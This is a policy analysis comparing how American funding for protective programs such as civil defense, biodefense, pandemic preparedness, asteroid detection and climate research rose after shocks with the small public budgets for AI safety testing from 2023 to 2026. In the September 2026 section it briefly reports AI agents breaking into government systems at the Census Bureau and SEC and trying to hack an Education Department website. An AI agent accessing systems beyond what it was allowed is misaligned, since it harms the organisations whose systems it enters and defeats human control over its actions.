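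The crisis mattered more than the argument for shelters. According to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961*, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York, the publisher Henry Luce and Eisenhower's civil defense office had spent years urging Americans to build home shelters, but hardly anyone had built one.

The new money paid for engineers to find fallout shelter space in existing buildings, mark it, and stock it with food and water. By November 1963 they had found 110 million spaces, more than twice as many as they expected, and stocked 14 million of them.

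By then Congress had lost interest. Kennedy asked for $695 million for fiscal 1963, and Congress provided roughly half of what it had given the year before. The Berlin crisis had passed. Kennedy had also become more cautious after his speech started an ugly public debate, in which magazines discussed whether a family could shoot neighbors who tried to get into its shelter. Part of his request was for subsidies to schools and hospitals that built shelters. Kennedy explained that the appropriations committees could not consider these subsidies because the bill authorizing them was still before the Armed Services committees. In July 1962 he complained that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested", according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*.

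Three months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the country to the edge of nuclear war. Some members of Congress said they regretted the cuts, and in September 1963 the House passed the bill to subsidize shelters. A few weeks later, the House subcommittee that controlled the money cut Kennedy's latest request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million. Its chairman, Albert Thomas, thought that shelters were useless and that the country's corner drugstores were already a stockpile of medical supplies. "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," he said. In 1964 a Senate subcommittee shelved the bill because President Johnson would not endorse it. By Johnson's last year in office, the civil defense budget was $60.5 million.

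Only four changes in American defense spending between 1950 and 2015 were abrupt enough to count as punctuations, and only the jump under Kennedy did not follow the start or end of a war. That jump is a borderline case, and it appears in a broad category of defense spending, of which civil defense made up just 14 percent. All four changes came with a new president or a change in war policy, which suggests that an election can matter as much as a disaster.

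The Soviet threat does not easily explain the rise and fall in funding, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing. Doubts about effectiveness do not fully explain it either. Blanchard, who worked for the federal emergency agency, says every government study from the period found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. But many officials had come to believe that the two countries were safer if neither could protect its population, because then neither would dare to attack. On that theory, a shelter program could make war more likely. Critics revived the argument in 1982, when President Reagan asked for $252 million and Congress gave him $147.8 million. Having an enemy had helped Kennedy get the money, but it also let opponents describe protection as preparation for war.

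### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone began mailing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. Many officials suspected foreign terrorists, and the Bush administration presented biodefense as part of the war on terrorism.

Federal spending against biological weapons rose almost fourfold in a year. The figures below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, which covers military and civilian programs.

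| Fiscal year | All biodefense | NIH biodefense research |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | $53 million |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | $198 million |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | $810 million |
| 2004 | $7.2 billion | $1,821 million |
| 2005 | $9.5 billion | $1,593 million |
| 2006 | $6.7 billion | $1,604 million |

The research budget is perhaps the best precedent for what AI safety advocates want, because it shows that a small protective research program can quickly become a large one. In 2025 dollars, it grew from about $96 million, not much more than AISI has now, to about $3 billion in three years. But NIH already had a budget of more than $20 billion, a system for reviewing grants, and thousands of infectious disease scientists who could apply for the new money. NIST, which houses the American AI testing center, has nothing comparable for AI.

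Congress also had to persuade companies to make drugs and vaccines that had no commercial market. A company that developed a new smallpox vaccine, for example, would depend on a single customer, the government, which might change its mind. In 2004, Project BioShield set aside $5.6 billion to buy such products over the next ten years. Companies still had to develop them, but they knew the money existed. The results were mixed, and the government canceled its first big contract, worth $877 million, after the company VaxGen ran into trouble with an anthrax vaccine.

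This advance funding was one reason the surge lasted. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013), which counts only civilian programs, puts their funding between $5.5 billion and $5.9 billion in nearly every year from 2006 to 2013. Inflation reduced the money's purchasing power by about 15 percent, but funding did not collapse as it had for civil defense, even though the anthrax attacks had ended in 2001.

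Sell and Watson classify 88 percent of the proposed 2014 biodefense budget as going to programs that also had other goals, such as research on how infections work. Scientists and hospitals would have wanted much of this funding even without the threat of bioterrorism. The programs with the fewest scientists backing them did worse. The 2014 proposal would have left funding for state and local health departments 30 percent below its 2002 level and funding for hospital preparedness 46 percent below its 2006 level.

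### How biodefense added to the danger

The most secure laboratories for research on dangerous germs, known as BSL-4, handle diseases such as Ebola that have no reliable treatment. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the United States had 5 before the 2001 attacks and 15 six years later, including at least one still being planned. BSL-3 laboratories, which handle anthrax and similar germs, were far more common, with 1,362 registered with the government in 2008, according to The Scientist.

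Experts told GAO that every high-security laboratory carries some risk because people make mistakes, so building more raises the total risk, and new laboratories with inexperienced staff raise it most. As recent examples, GAO cited Texas A&M University's failure to report that its workers had been exposed to dangerous germs and a power outage at a new BSL-4 laboratory in Atlanta. No federal agency knew how many high-security laboratories the country had, so none could judge whether the protection the laboratories offered was worth the added danger.

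GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended putting a single body in charge of national planning for these laboratories. The White House's national security staff did not respond until 2012, when it disagreed. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* covers a later audit, which found that agencies had added laboratories to suit their own missions and available funding, without a national plan.

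The anthrax investigation made these worries more serious. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, had sent the letters, acting alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence. If the department was right, someone inside the biodefense program carried out the attacks that led Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on biodefense.

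The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that less than 2 percent of the money between 2001 and 2008 went to stopping attackers from getting biological weapons, most of it for securing materials and employing former weapons scientists in the old Soviet Union. A large AI safety program could make similar mistakes. Its testers would need to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities to measure them, and every new laboratory with a copy of the model's weights would be another place where someone could steal them.

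### Operation Warp Speed and the plan that followed

Pandemic preparedness has received large sums without an enemy at least once. In November 2005, when bird flu had killed dozens of people in Asia but nobody in the United States, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts nearly $8 billion spent on pandemic and avian flu during this period. Congress was probably more generous because the government had recently been embarrassed by its lack of preparation for Hurricane Katrina.

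The response to COVID-19 was much larger. According to KFF's *Global Funding Across U.S. COVID-19 Supplemental Funding Bills*, Congress passed its first emergency funding act on March 6, 2020, and five more over the next year. The Congressional Research Service (2021) calculates that the five acts of 2020 gave federal health agencies $305.6 billion.

Some of this paid for Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020 and committed more than $10 billion to vaccines. Companies normally finish testing a vaccine before they build the factories to make it, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid several companies to do both at once and agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The government accepted that it might pay for useless vaccines to get a useful one sooner. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December 2020.

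President Trump called the virus an "invisible enemy" and compared Warp Speed to the Manhattan Project. He could use the language of war even though nobody was attacking, but Congress probably did not need that language to fund the program. Thousands of people were dying, businesses had closed, and a vaccine was an obvious way out.

Several groups tried to use the experience to prepare for the next pandemic. In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials, proposed an "Apollo Program for Biodefense" at about $10 billion a year for ten years. In September the Biden administration published its own plan, for $65.3 billion. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan* reports that the money would be spread over seven to ten years, with more than half for vaccines and treatments. Healio's *Is the US prepared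 for the next pandemic?* (2024) notes that the administration's plan likened biological threats to terrorism and cyberattacks and, like the commission's, called for an effort on the scale of Apollo.

Congress never funded it as a program.

| Date | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | $30 billion over four years for preparedness | Democrats moved it into a larger budget bill and reduced it |
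| September 2021 | $15 billion to $20 billion as a first payment on the $65.3 billion plan | A House committee approved $16 billion, but the bill died in the Senate |
| March 2022 | $22 billion for the current pandemic | House leaders cut it to $15.6 billion, then dropped it |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years for preparedness | Congress did not provide it |
| Late 2022 | $10 billion for the current pandemic | Congress did not provide it |

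The 2021 requests come from NY1 (2021). An opinion article in The Hill gives the committee's $16 billion figure and reports that senators were discussing no more than $8 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *End of COVID funds?* (2022) covers the shrinking request for the current pandemic. The largest figure is from the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022).

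Congress did fund some pandemic preparedness. The relief act of March 2021 included $10 billion for it (Common Dreams, 2021). In December 2022 Congress also passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a $1.7 trillion spending package. The act created a White House pandemic office and improved health data collection but brought no major new funding, although the rest of the package included modest increases for existing programs (Axios, *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews*, 2022). In 2023 the administration funded better COVID-19 vaccines by redirecting $5 billion that Congress had already provided.

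Kingdon's theory would have predicted a better result, because in September 2021 COVID-19 was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day, a detailed proposal was ready, and the president's party controlled both chambers of Congress. But the Democrats could not lose a single vote in the Senate, and preparedness had to compete with child care, climate and health insurance in the same bill. Common Dreams contrasts preparedness with a proposed expansion of Medicare, which had the support of AARP, the powerful lobby for older Americans. Health officials lobbied for preparedness, but they could not threaten anyone's re-election. Republicans later argued that Congress had already provided billions.

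The difference between response and preparation is clearest in the vaccine market. Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Axios that nobody will pay for a vaccine against a disease that is not yet making people ill, unless the government does. Voters may be about as reluctant as companies to pay for protection before a threat causes harm.

Warp Speed's success did not protect funding for the technology behind it. In August 2025 the health department canceled almost $500 million in projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been ready first in 2020. Supporters are still pushing for preparedness. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports on the agencies' latest appeal, and *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, announced another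 bill in November 2026.

### The search for dangerous asteroids

In July 1994, about twenty pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Some left dark marks as wide as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. During the impacts, the House Science Committee voted to have NASA plan a search for large asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth.

In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of nearby asteroids more than a kilometer wide within ten years, and it more or less succeeded on only about $4 million a year. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 meters wide by 2020 but did not provide the money, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline.

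On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters wide that nobody had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows across the region and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass, but killed no one. The next month, NASA's administrator told a congressional hearing that if a large asteroid were three weeks away, the best advice would be to pray.

| Fiscal year | NASA's budget for finding and deflecting asteroids |
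|---|---|
| 2009 | about $4 million |
| 2012 | about $20 million |
| 2014 | about $40 million |
| 2016 | about $50 million |
| 2019 | about $150 million |

The budget had already grown fivefold before the Chelyabinsk explosion. In 2010 President Obama had set a goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid, which gave NASA another reason to look for them. Chelyabinsk probably helped to double the budget in 2014. Much of the later growth paid for a spacecraft, DART. NASA deliberately crashed it into a small asteroid in 2022 as a test, and the impact changed the asteroid's path.

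Planetary defense is the best example here of steady growth. The program had no enemy and no deaths to point to, but it had goals that anyone could check. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids exist and count how many they have found, and anyone with a good telescope could confirm that DART had worked. No industry stood to lose from the program, so none lobbied against it. Even so, after 25 years its budget was still far below $1 billion a year.

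### Climate research after the summer of 1988

The summer of 1988 was exceptionally hot in much of the United States, and drought ruined crops across the Midwest. On June 23, with the temperature in Washington close to 100 degrees, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the warming of recent years was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony made front pages. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

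In office, Bush mostly offered research. His administration started the US Global Change Research Program in 1989, and Congress put it into law the next year. Its official budget rose from $134 million in fiscal 1989 to about $950 million in 1991 and about $1.8 billion in 1995. Those figures exaggerate the growth because the program coordinated research at several agencies, and officials added existing projects to its budget. Most of the money went to satellites that NASA had been planning for years. Still, part of the increase was real, and the program received well over $1 billion a year for decades.

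Many critics thought the research was a substitute for action. Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, opposed limits on greenhouse gases and argued that the science was too uncertain to justify them. Paying for more research was consistent with that position and much cheaper than changing how the country produced energy. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that the program concentrated on reducing scientific uncertainty and gave officials too little information they could use to make decisions, although the 1990 law had called for such information.

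The charge plausibly explains why the administration liked the program, but it is less clear that the research delayed limits on emissions. In 1997, after eight years of the research, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. Given that vote, Congress probably would not have restricted emissions earlier even without the research.

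AI safety advocates might benefit from the same motive. A government that does not want to regulate AI companies could fund safety research to show that it is doing something, and the companies might support the funding to avoid regulation. This would be a route to a large budget, but it could leave advocates with a research program whose findings nobody had to follow.

### What separated success from failure

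| Program | Trigger | Who framed it, and how | Before | After | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defense | Berlin crisis, 1961 | Kennedy: insurance against nuclear war | about $65 million a year in the mid-1950s | $207.6 million in extra funds for fiscal 1962 | One year at the peak |
| Biodefense | September 11 and anthrax letters, 2001 | Bush administration: defense against terrorism | $1.3 billion in 2001 | $7.2 billion in 2004 | More than ten years |
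| Pandemic preparedness | COVID-19, 2020 | Biden administration: a threat like terrorism that needs an Apollo program | No fund of this size | $10 billion in 2021 and small increases, out of $65.3 billion planned | Most emergency money was not renewed |
| Asteroid detection | Jupiter impacts, 1994; Chelyabinsk, 2013 | Astronomers and the House Science Committee: a natural disaster that people can prevent | about $4 million in 2009 | about $150 million in 2019 | Grew for a decade |
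| Climate research | Heat and drought, 1988 | Hansen: a present danger; Bush administration: a question for science | $134 million in 1989 | about $950 million in 1991, partly relabeled | More than thirty years |

The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and each program defines its budget differently. There are also about as many plausible explanations as programs, so almost any explanation could be made to fit. All five programs are American and well known, and a different five might suggest something else. For instance, federal agencies spent more than $8 billion in the late 1990s to keep their computers from failing when the year 2000 arrived. A known fault with a fixed date prompted that spending, without an enemy or a previous disaster. The comparison also leaves out programs that never reached a budget request.

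Given those limits, a human enemy looks neither necessary nor sufficient. Climate research, flu preparedness and the COVID-19 response all received more than a billion dollars without one. Civil defense had the most dangerous enemy of the five but kept its large budget for only a year. Biodefense is the strongest evidence on the other side, because five deaths from anthrax led to far more lasting spending than most diseases that kill thousands. But that spending also followed the September 11 attacks, and nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to the anthrax letters alone.

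Present harm predicts the amount of funding better than the presence of an enemy does. Congress gave health agencies $305.6 billion in a single year to deal with COVID-19, but would not commit a fifth of that over seven to ten years to prevent a repeat, even though the disease and most of the agencies were the same. Prevention programs can still grow without present harm, as asteroid detection and flu preparedness both did before anyone in the United States had died. Advocates of prevention seem to do best when they ask for less money or can point to a recent disaster elsewhere.

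People also need to believe that the remedy works. Trials can show whether a vaccine protects people, but Thomas could dismiss fallout shelters because nobody could test them without a nuclear war. Alignment research is closer to shelters than to vaccines in this respect. A safety program could, however, include work with more visible results, such as fixing the software flaws that AI systems find.

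Cost on its own matters less than advocates might expect. By some estimates, Operation Warp Speed cost more than the first payment the Biden administration requested for pandemic preparedness, yet Congress accepted it at once. Figures that seemed to have no limit, such as the $300 billion guess for civil defense, hurt programs' chances of funding. The asteroid detection program avoided this problem by starting small and requesting more money after meeting a target.

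The programs that lasted had recipients who wanted the money every year. University scientists and drug companies defended biodefense, and NASA and its satellite builders defended climate research. Almost nobody defended shelters, and local health departments were too weak to protect their share. It also helped if the work was useful even if the feared disaster never came, as most biodefense research was. In the 1970s, civil defense officials tried to do the same by preparing for floods and hurricanes as well as nuclear war. This won them support from state governments, but in 1975 the White House budget office tried to halve their budget, arguing that natural disasters were not a federal responsibility.

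Potential recipients of AI safety funding include universities and companies that test or secure AI systems. The research could also be useful without a catastrophe, because businesses want models that reliably follow instructions. It is harder to predict whether the developers of those models would support a program. They would welcome public money for research they now pay for themselves, but a testing program might delay their products. Drug companies did not face a similar risk from Project BioShield, which did not threaten sales of their other drugs.

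## What the AI shocks of 2023 to 2026 did to public budgets

Several AI events since late 2022 have alarmed the public or politicians, so we can compare the attention each one drew with the money that followed. It is too early to complete that comparison. Birkland allowed two years for attention to rise after a disaster, and the most alarming of these events reached Congress only in September 2026.

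### Britain's £100 million taskforce

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a much more capable model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Together the releases convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, though neither did any obvious harm. About a week after GPT-4 appeared, more than a thousand researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

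On April 24, 2023, less than six weeks after GPT-4's release, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The government modeled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, a body that reported directly to ministers and could move faster than an ordinary department. The purpose was partly safety, but the government also wanted Britain to have its own expertise in the large models behind systems like ChatGPT, and businesses to use those models widely.

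The taskforce focused more on safety over the following months. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about a race to build "God-like AI", became its chair in June. In November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government had therefore committed the money, partly for reasons of national ambition, before the people in charge decided to spend it mainly on safety.

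Some of the money that Britain announced for AI that spring was not a response to GPT-4. The largest item, £900 million for computing, was in a budget that the government published only a day after GPT-4's release.

The safety money lasted longer than some of the computing money. In 2023 the government promised to fund the institute at its 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. When Labour took office in July 2024, it kept the institute but shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, part of which it later revived.

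In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. Presenting its work as security did not bring a large budget increase. The government planned a small cut after 2025/26, followed by flat funding. The new name may have prevented a larger cut, but there is no way to tell.

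The events of 2026 do not seem to have changed the plan either. In November, ABC News put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. That ratio is consistent with the £60 million ministers had already promised.

### America's first $10 million

American politicians paid as much attention to AI in 2023. Senators questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a televised hearing in May and invited technology leaders to a series of private forums that autumn. President Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October, and his administration announced the American AI Safety Institute two days later.

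Congress first funded the institute in March 2024, allowing NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. Two months later, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called for at least $32 billion a year for nonmilitary AI research and development. The safety institute was one of many bodies they wanted to support. Congress never provided anything close to that sum, and its spending agreement for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, again limited the center to $10 million.

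In response to the same surge of public interest, Britain initially committed about twelve times as much money as the United States. The British sum covered more than one year, so the yearly gap was smaller. Sunak needed only the Treasury's agreement, whereas the American institute had to wait for a spending bill that Congress passed more than five months late.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 2027 request

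In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems first. Epoch AI, a research group, later judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. In Birkland's terms, the announcement revealed possible future harm, but it came from the developer and nobody had been hurt yet.

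President Trump's budget for fiscal 2027 appeared in the same month. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) describes a shift of money from cybersecurity and standards to AI and quantum research. CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks from hackers, was among the agencies facing cuts. Agencies and the White House spend months preparing a budget, so its contents were almost certainly settled before the Mythos announcement.

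In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, AI was the only program for which the administration wanted an increase. Under the request, the agency's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that reduction came from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added, but most of the agency's own research would shrink too. The AI center would get an extra $16 million, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million and pay for 34 new positions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's new budget at $28 million, probably because it includes an adjustment for inflation.

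NIST planned to spend $11 million of the increase on testing new systems quickly, including foreign ones. The other $5 million was for research, publishing evaluations of frontier models, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". With the increase, the center would publish eight evaluations in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year by 2029. The center had stopped publishing these evaluations by August 2026, so even the target of four now looks doubtful.

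Rivalry was the official reason for the increase. NIST wrote that the money would speed up American innovation, spread American AI abroad and support "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It said this work included studying Chinese models and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. This gives some support to the rival view, since the administration did not request an increase for any other part of NIST. But the increase was only $16 million, less than 2 percent of what the administration wanted to cut from the agency as a whole.

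In June, the House Science Committee approved the bill to put the center into law, in a vote that Roll Call reports was unanimous. The bill's $20 million a year was less than the president had requested for 2027. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress. Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew two amendments, one for $100 million and one to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, because he did not yet know the right numbers.

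The committee was friendly and met two months after Mythos, and nobody voted against the center. Babin and Obernolte both wanted more than the bill's $20 million, but neither had a cost estimate he was ready to defend, and the figure did not change.

### The warnings of September 2026

The next shock had more of the features Birkland looked for. By September, several reports had described AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, breaking into outside computer systems. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

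In the same month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Politicians responded within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists several other efforts from that week, most of which used ideas legislators already had.

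Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on a bill the two senators had introduced a year earlier. The bill would create a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI, run by the Energy Department rather than NIST. In their letter, the senators cited the recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that companies' own evaluations were not enough. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted their bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pressed for a broader law, the Frontier Act.

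This pattern of advocates attaching an existing proposal to a new problem fits Kingdon's theory. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also raised the possibility of a second government institution testing AI, and Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests that such competition between institutions can lead to rapid change.

It led to nothing before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". On September 14 Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He used competition with China as a reason to do less about safety, saying that China's president had promised to put nothing in AI's way. He also said that data centers would bring greater economic development than oil or the internet.

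On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry. ABC News reports that he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. He also created a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

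These measures cost little. A president who wants to show concern after a shock can issue an order, appoint advisers, rename an office or negotiate a pledge without asking Congress for money. In November the testing center had a new name, CAISSI, but its budget was still $10 million a year.

Two former officials told ABC News that the White House had also asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might change or suppress unwelcome findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, but it had not done so by then.

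| Event | Attention | Public money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 and March 2023 | Open letter, Senate hearing, international summit | Britain: £100 million taskforce. United States: up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day | No increase in the American center's appropriation |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public warning from the developer about hacking | No increase so far; the $27 million request was probably settled beforehand |
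| Agent break-ins and staff warnings, September 2026 | Several bipartisan proposals within about a week; a White House meeting with executives | No increase so far |

The two releases at the top of the table brought the only new funding, though they did no visible harm, so money did not rise with the seriousness of the event. Both came when neither country had a government body to test advanced AI. A government can respond to a first shock by creating a small institute, but after later shocks it can point to the institute it already has.

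### The 2027 spending bills

The House and Senate have each drafted a bill that would fund NIST in fiscal 2027. The House version, which came first, would cut science agencies' budgets, though less deeply than the president wanted (McKenzie, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved it by a vote of 32 to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

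The House figure for NIST's laboratories, the account that pays for the AI center, is slightly below the president's request. Gates and Szakal list $843.9 million for 2026, a request of $729.2 million for 2027 and a House figure of $725.4 million. They give no separate House amount for the center. The center could still receive $27 million under the House total, but NIST would then have to cut its other research slightly more than the administration had planned.

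The Senate committee released its draft in mid-November, after the September warnings. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents support for AI research as a way to improve American competitiveness, and lists it with quantum science and weather research. The bill would provide about $81 billion, roughly 8,000 times CAISSI's budget, so a tenfold increase for the center would equal only about 0.1 percent of the total. The increase would still have to compete with other programs for the same limited sum.

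Both chambers used the rivalry with China to defend money for space. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes $24.9 billion for NASA as positioning the country to win "the race against China to the Moon". Trump proposed cutting NASA's budget by 23 percent, but the House would keep it level at $24.4 billion. The House accepted a 20 percent cut to NSF, however, despite universities' warnings that China had overtaken the United States in research spending. The China argument evidently works better for a program that astronauts made popular by flying around the moon in April than for university research in general.

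A request from November shows how much faster the government can seek money after a different kind of shock. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that on November 12 the administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control. The next day a fault led the aviation agency to stop flights nationwide. By November 17 the request had grown to $50.1 billion. Congress may provide less, and the administration had wanted most of the money before the fault, but the increase within four days of the fault was 2,000 times CAISSI's annual budget.

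The grounding immediately inconvenienced passengers, and officials already had a costed plan. The agents' intrusions into government websites disrupted few people, and the only costed AI safety plan that officials could simply enlarge was worth $27 million.

None of these amounts is final. The temporary funding law expires on December 11. Trapnell reports that the administration has suggested another extension to March 31, while some Democrats prefer one ending in February. *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026) reported on December 4 that Senate leaders wanted to release a bill's text that weekend. The main obstacle was the Democrats' demand to block money for offensive operations against Iran. The center's budget therefore depends on resolving a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

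### Five billion dollars for the Genesis Mission

The administration committed much more money to another AI program without waiting for that bargain. In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI. It had no defined budget at first, but in July 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion.

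*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. If the full $5 billion went to these projects, they would receive an average of about $18 million each, more than CAISSI gets in a year. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports further awards in the autumn of $159 million for projects and $96 million for early-career scientists.

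Trump's order said the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and compared the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Kratsios told Congress that the aim was to build "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world". The official case therefore combined rivalry with a promise of useful discoveries, such as new materials and energy technologies. Advocates of AI safety can use the first argument, but the second is harder for them to use because safety work mainly prevents accidents.

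Genesis mostly changes what existing science budgets pay for, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that a rival brings in large sums. Kovac reports that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. At the same hearing, legislators asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. Rivalry helped to justify moving money from some scientists to others, which is much easier than persuading Congress to spend more.

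That still matters for AI safety because it shows that a president can draw on several agencies at once, not just NIST. A future president who cared about AI safety could tell the Energy Department, NSF and the military research agencies to favor it when awarding grants. Redirecting a fifth of the Genesis commitment would provide $1 billion. The change would be quick and would not require a disaster, but the scientists who lost funding would object, and the next president could reverse the decision just as easily.

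Genesis also had enough research to fund. Its organizers could pick about one application in eighteen, because AI for science attracts chemists, physicists and biologists who can add AI to research they were already doing. Alignment research draws on a much smaller community.

### Supporters and opponents after the November elections

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will change who leads the AI debate in Congress from January. Lieu had suggested to his party's leaders that a Democratic House should create a bipartisan select committee on AI. Such a committee could hold hearings and keep attention on AI, but only the appropriations committees could fund a program.

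Concern about AI does not follow party lines closely. Hawley, Moran, Babin and Obernolte are Republicans who want the government to do more testing or impose some safeguards, while Johnson and Trump are wary of regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at an AI conference in September alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that possible candidates for president in 2028 were hurrying to publish AI proposals. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a plan, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to bring in outside oversight of AI companies sooner.

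Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy used Sputnik and the missile gap in a similar way when they sought the presidency, but they argued that the government was doing too little and should build more. Most of the proposals from September 2026 would instead restrict companies. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until new rules exist, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their bill would create a Department of AI, which would need a budget, but it has little chance of passing. If a shock leads Congress to act, the result could easily be a strict law and a testing center that is still understaffed.

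The AI companies are divided too, and sometimes one company supports both sides. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the testing center more money. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all called for more government oversight in 2026, which put them at odds with Trump. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political action committee launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to help candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, twice the American center's annual budget, to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

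These groups are fighting over rules, and neither side has made research money its main demand, which may leave room for agreement on funding. A company that dislikes mandatory licensing could accept a well-funded center that tests models by agreement, and a company that wants licensing would need such a center to carry it out. The Frontier Act is meant to build on this common ground by combining a permanent center with limits on state AI laws. Those limits could lose the votes of politicians who support state regulation, because they would have to give it up to get the center.

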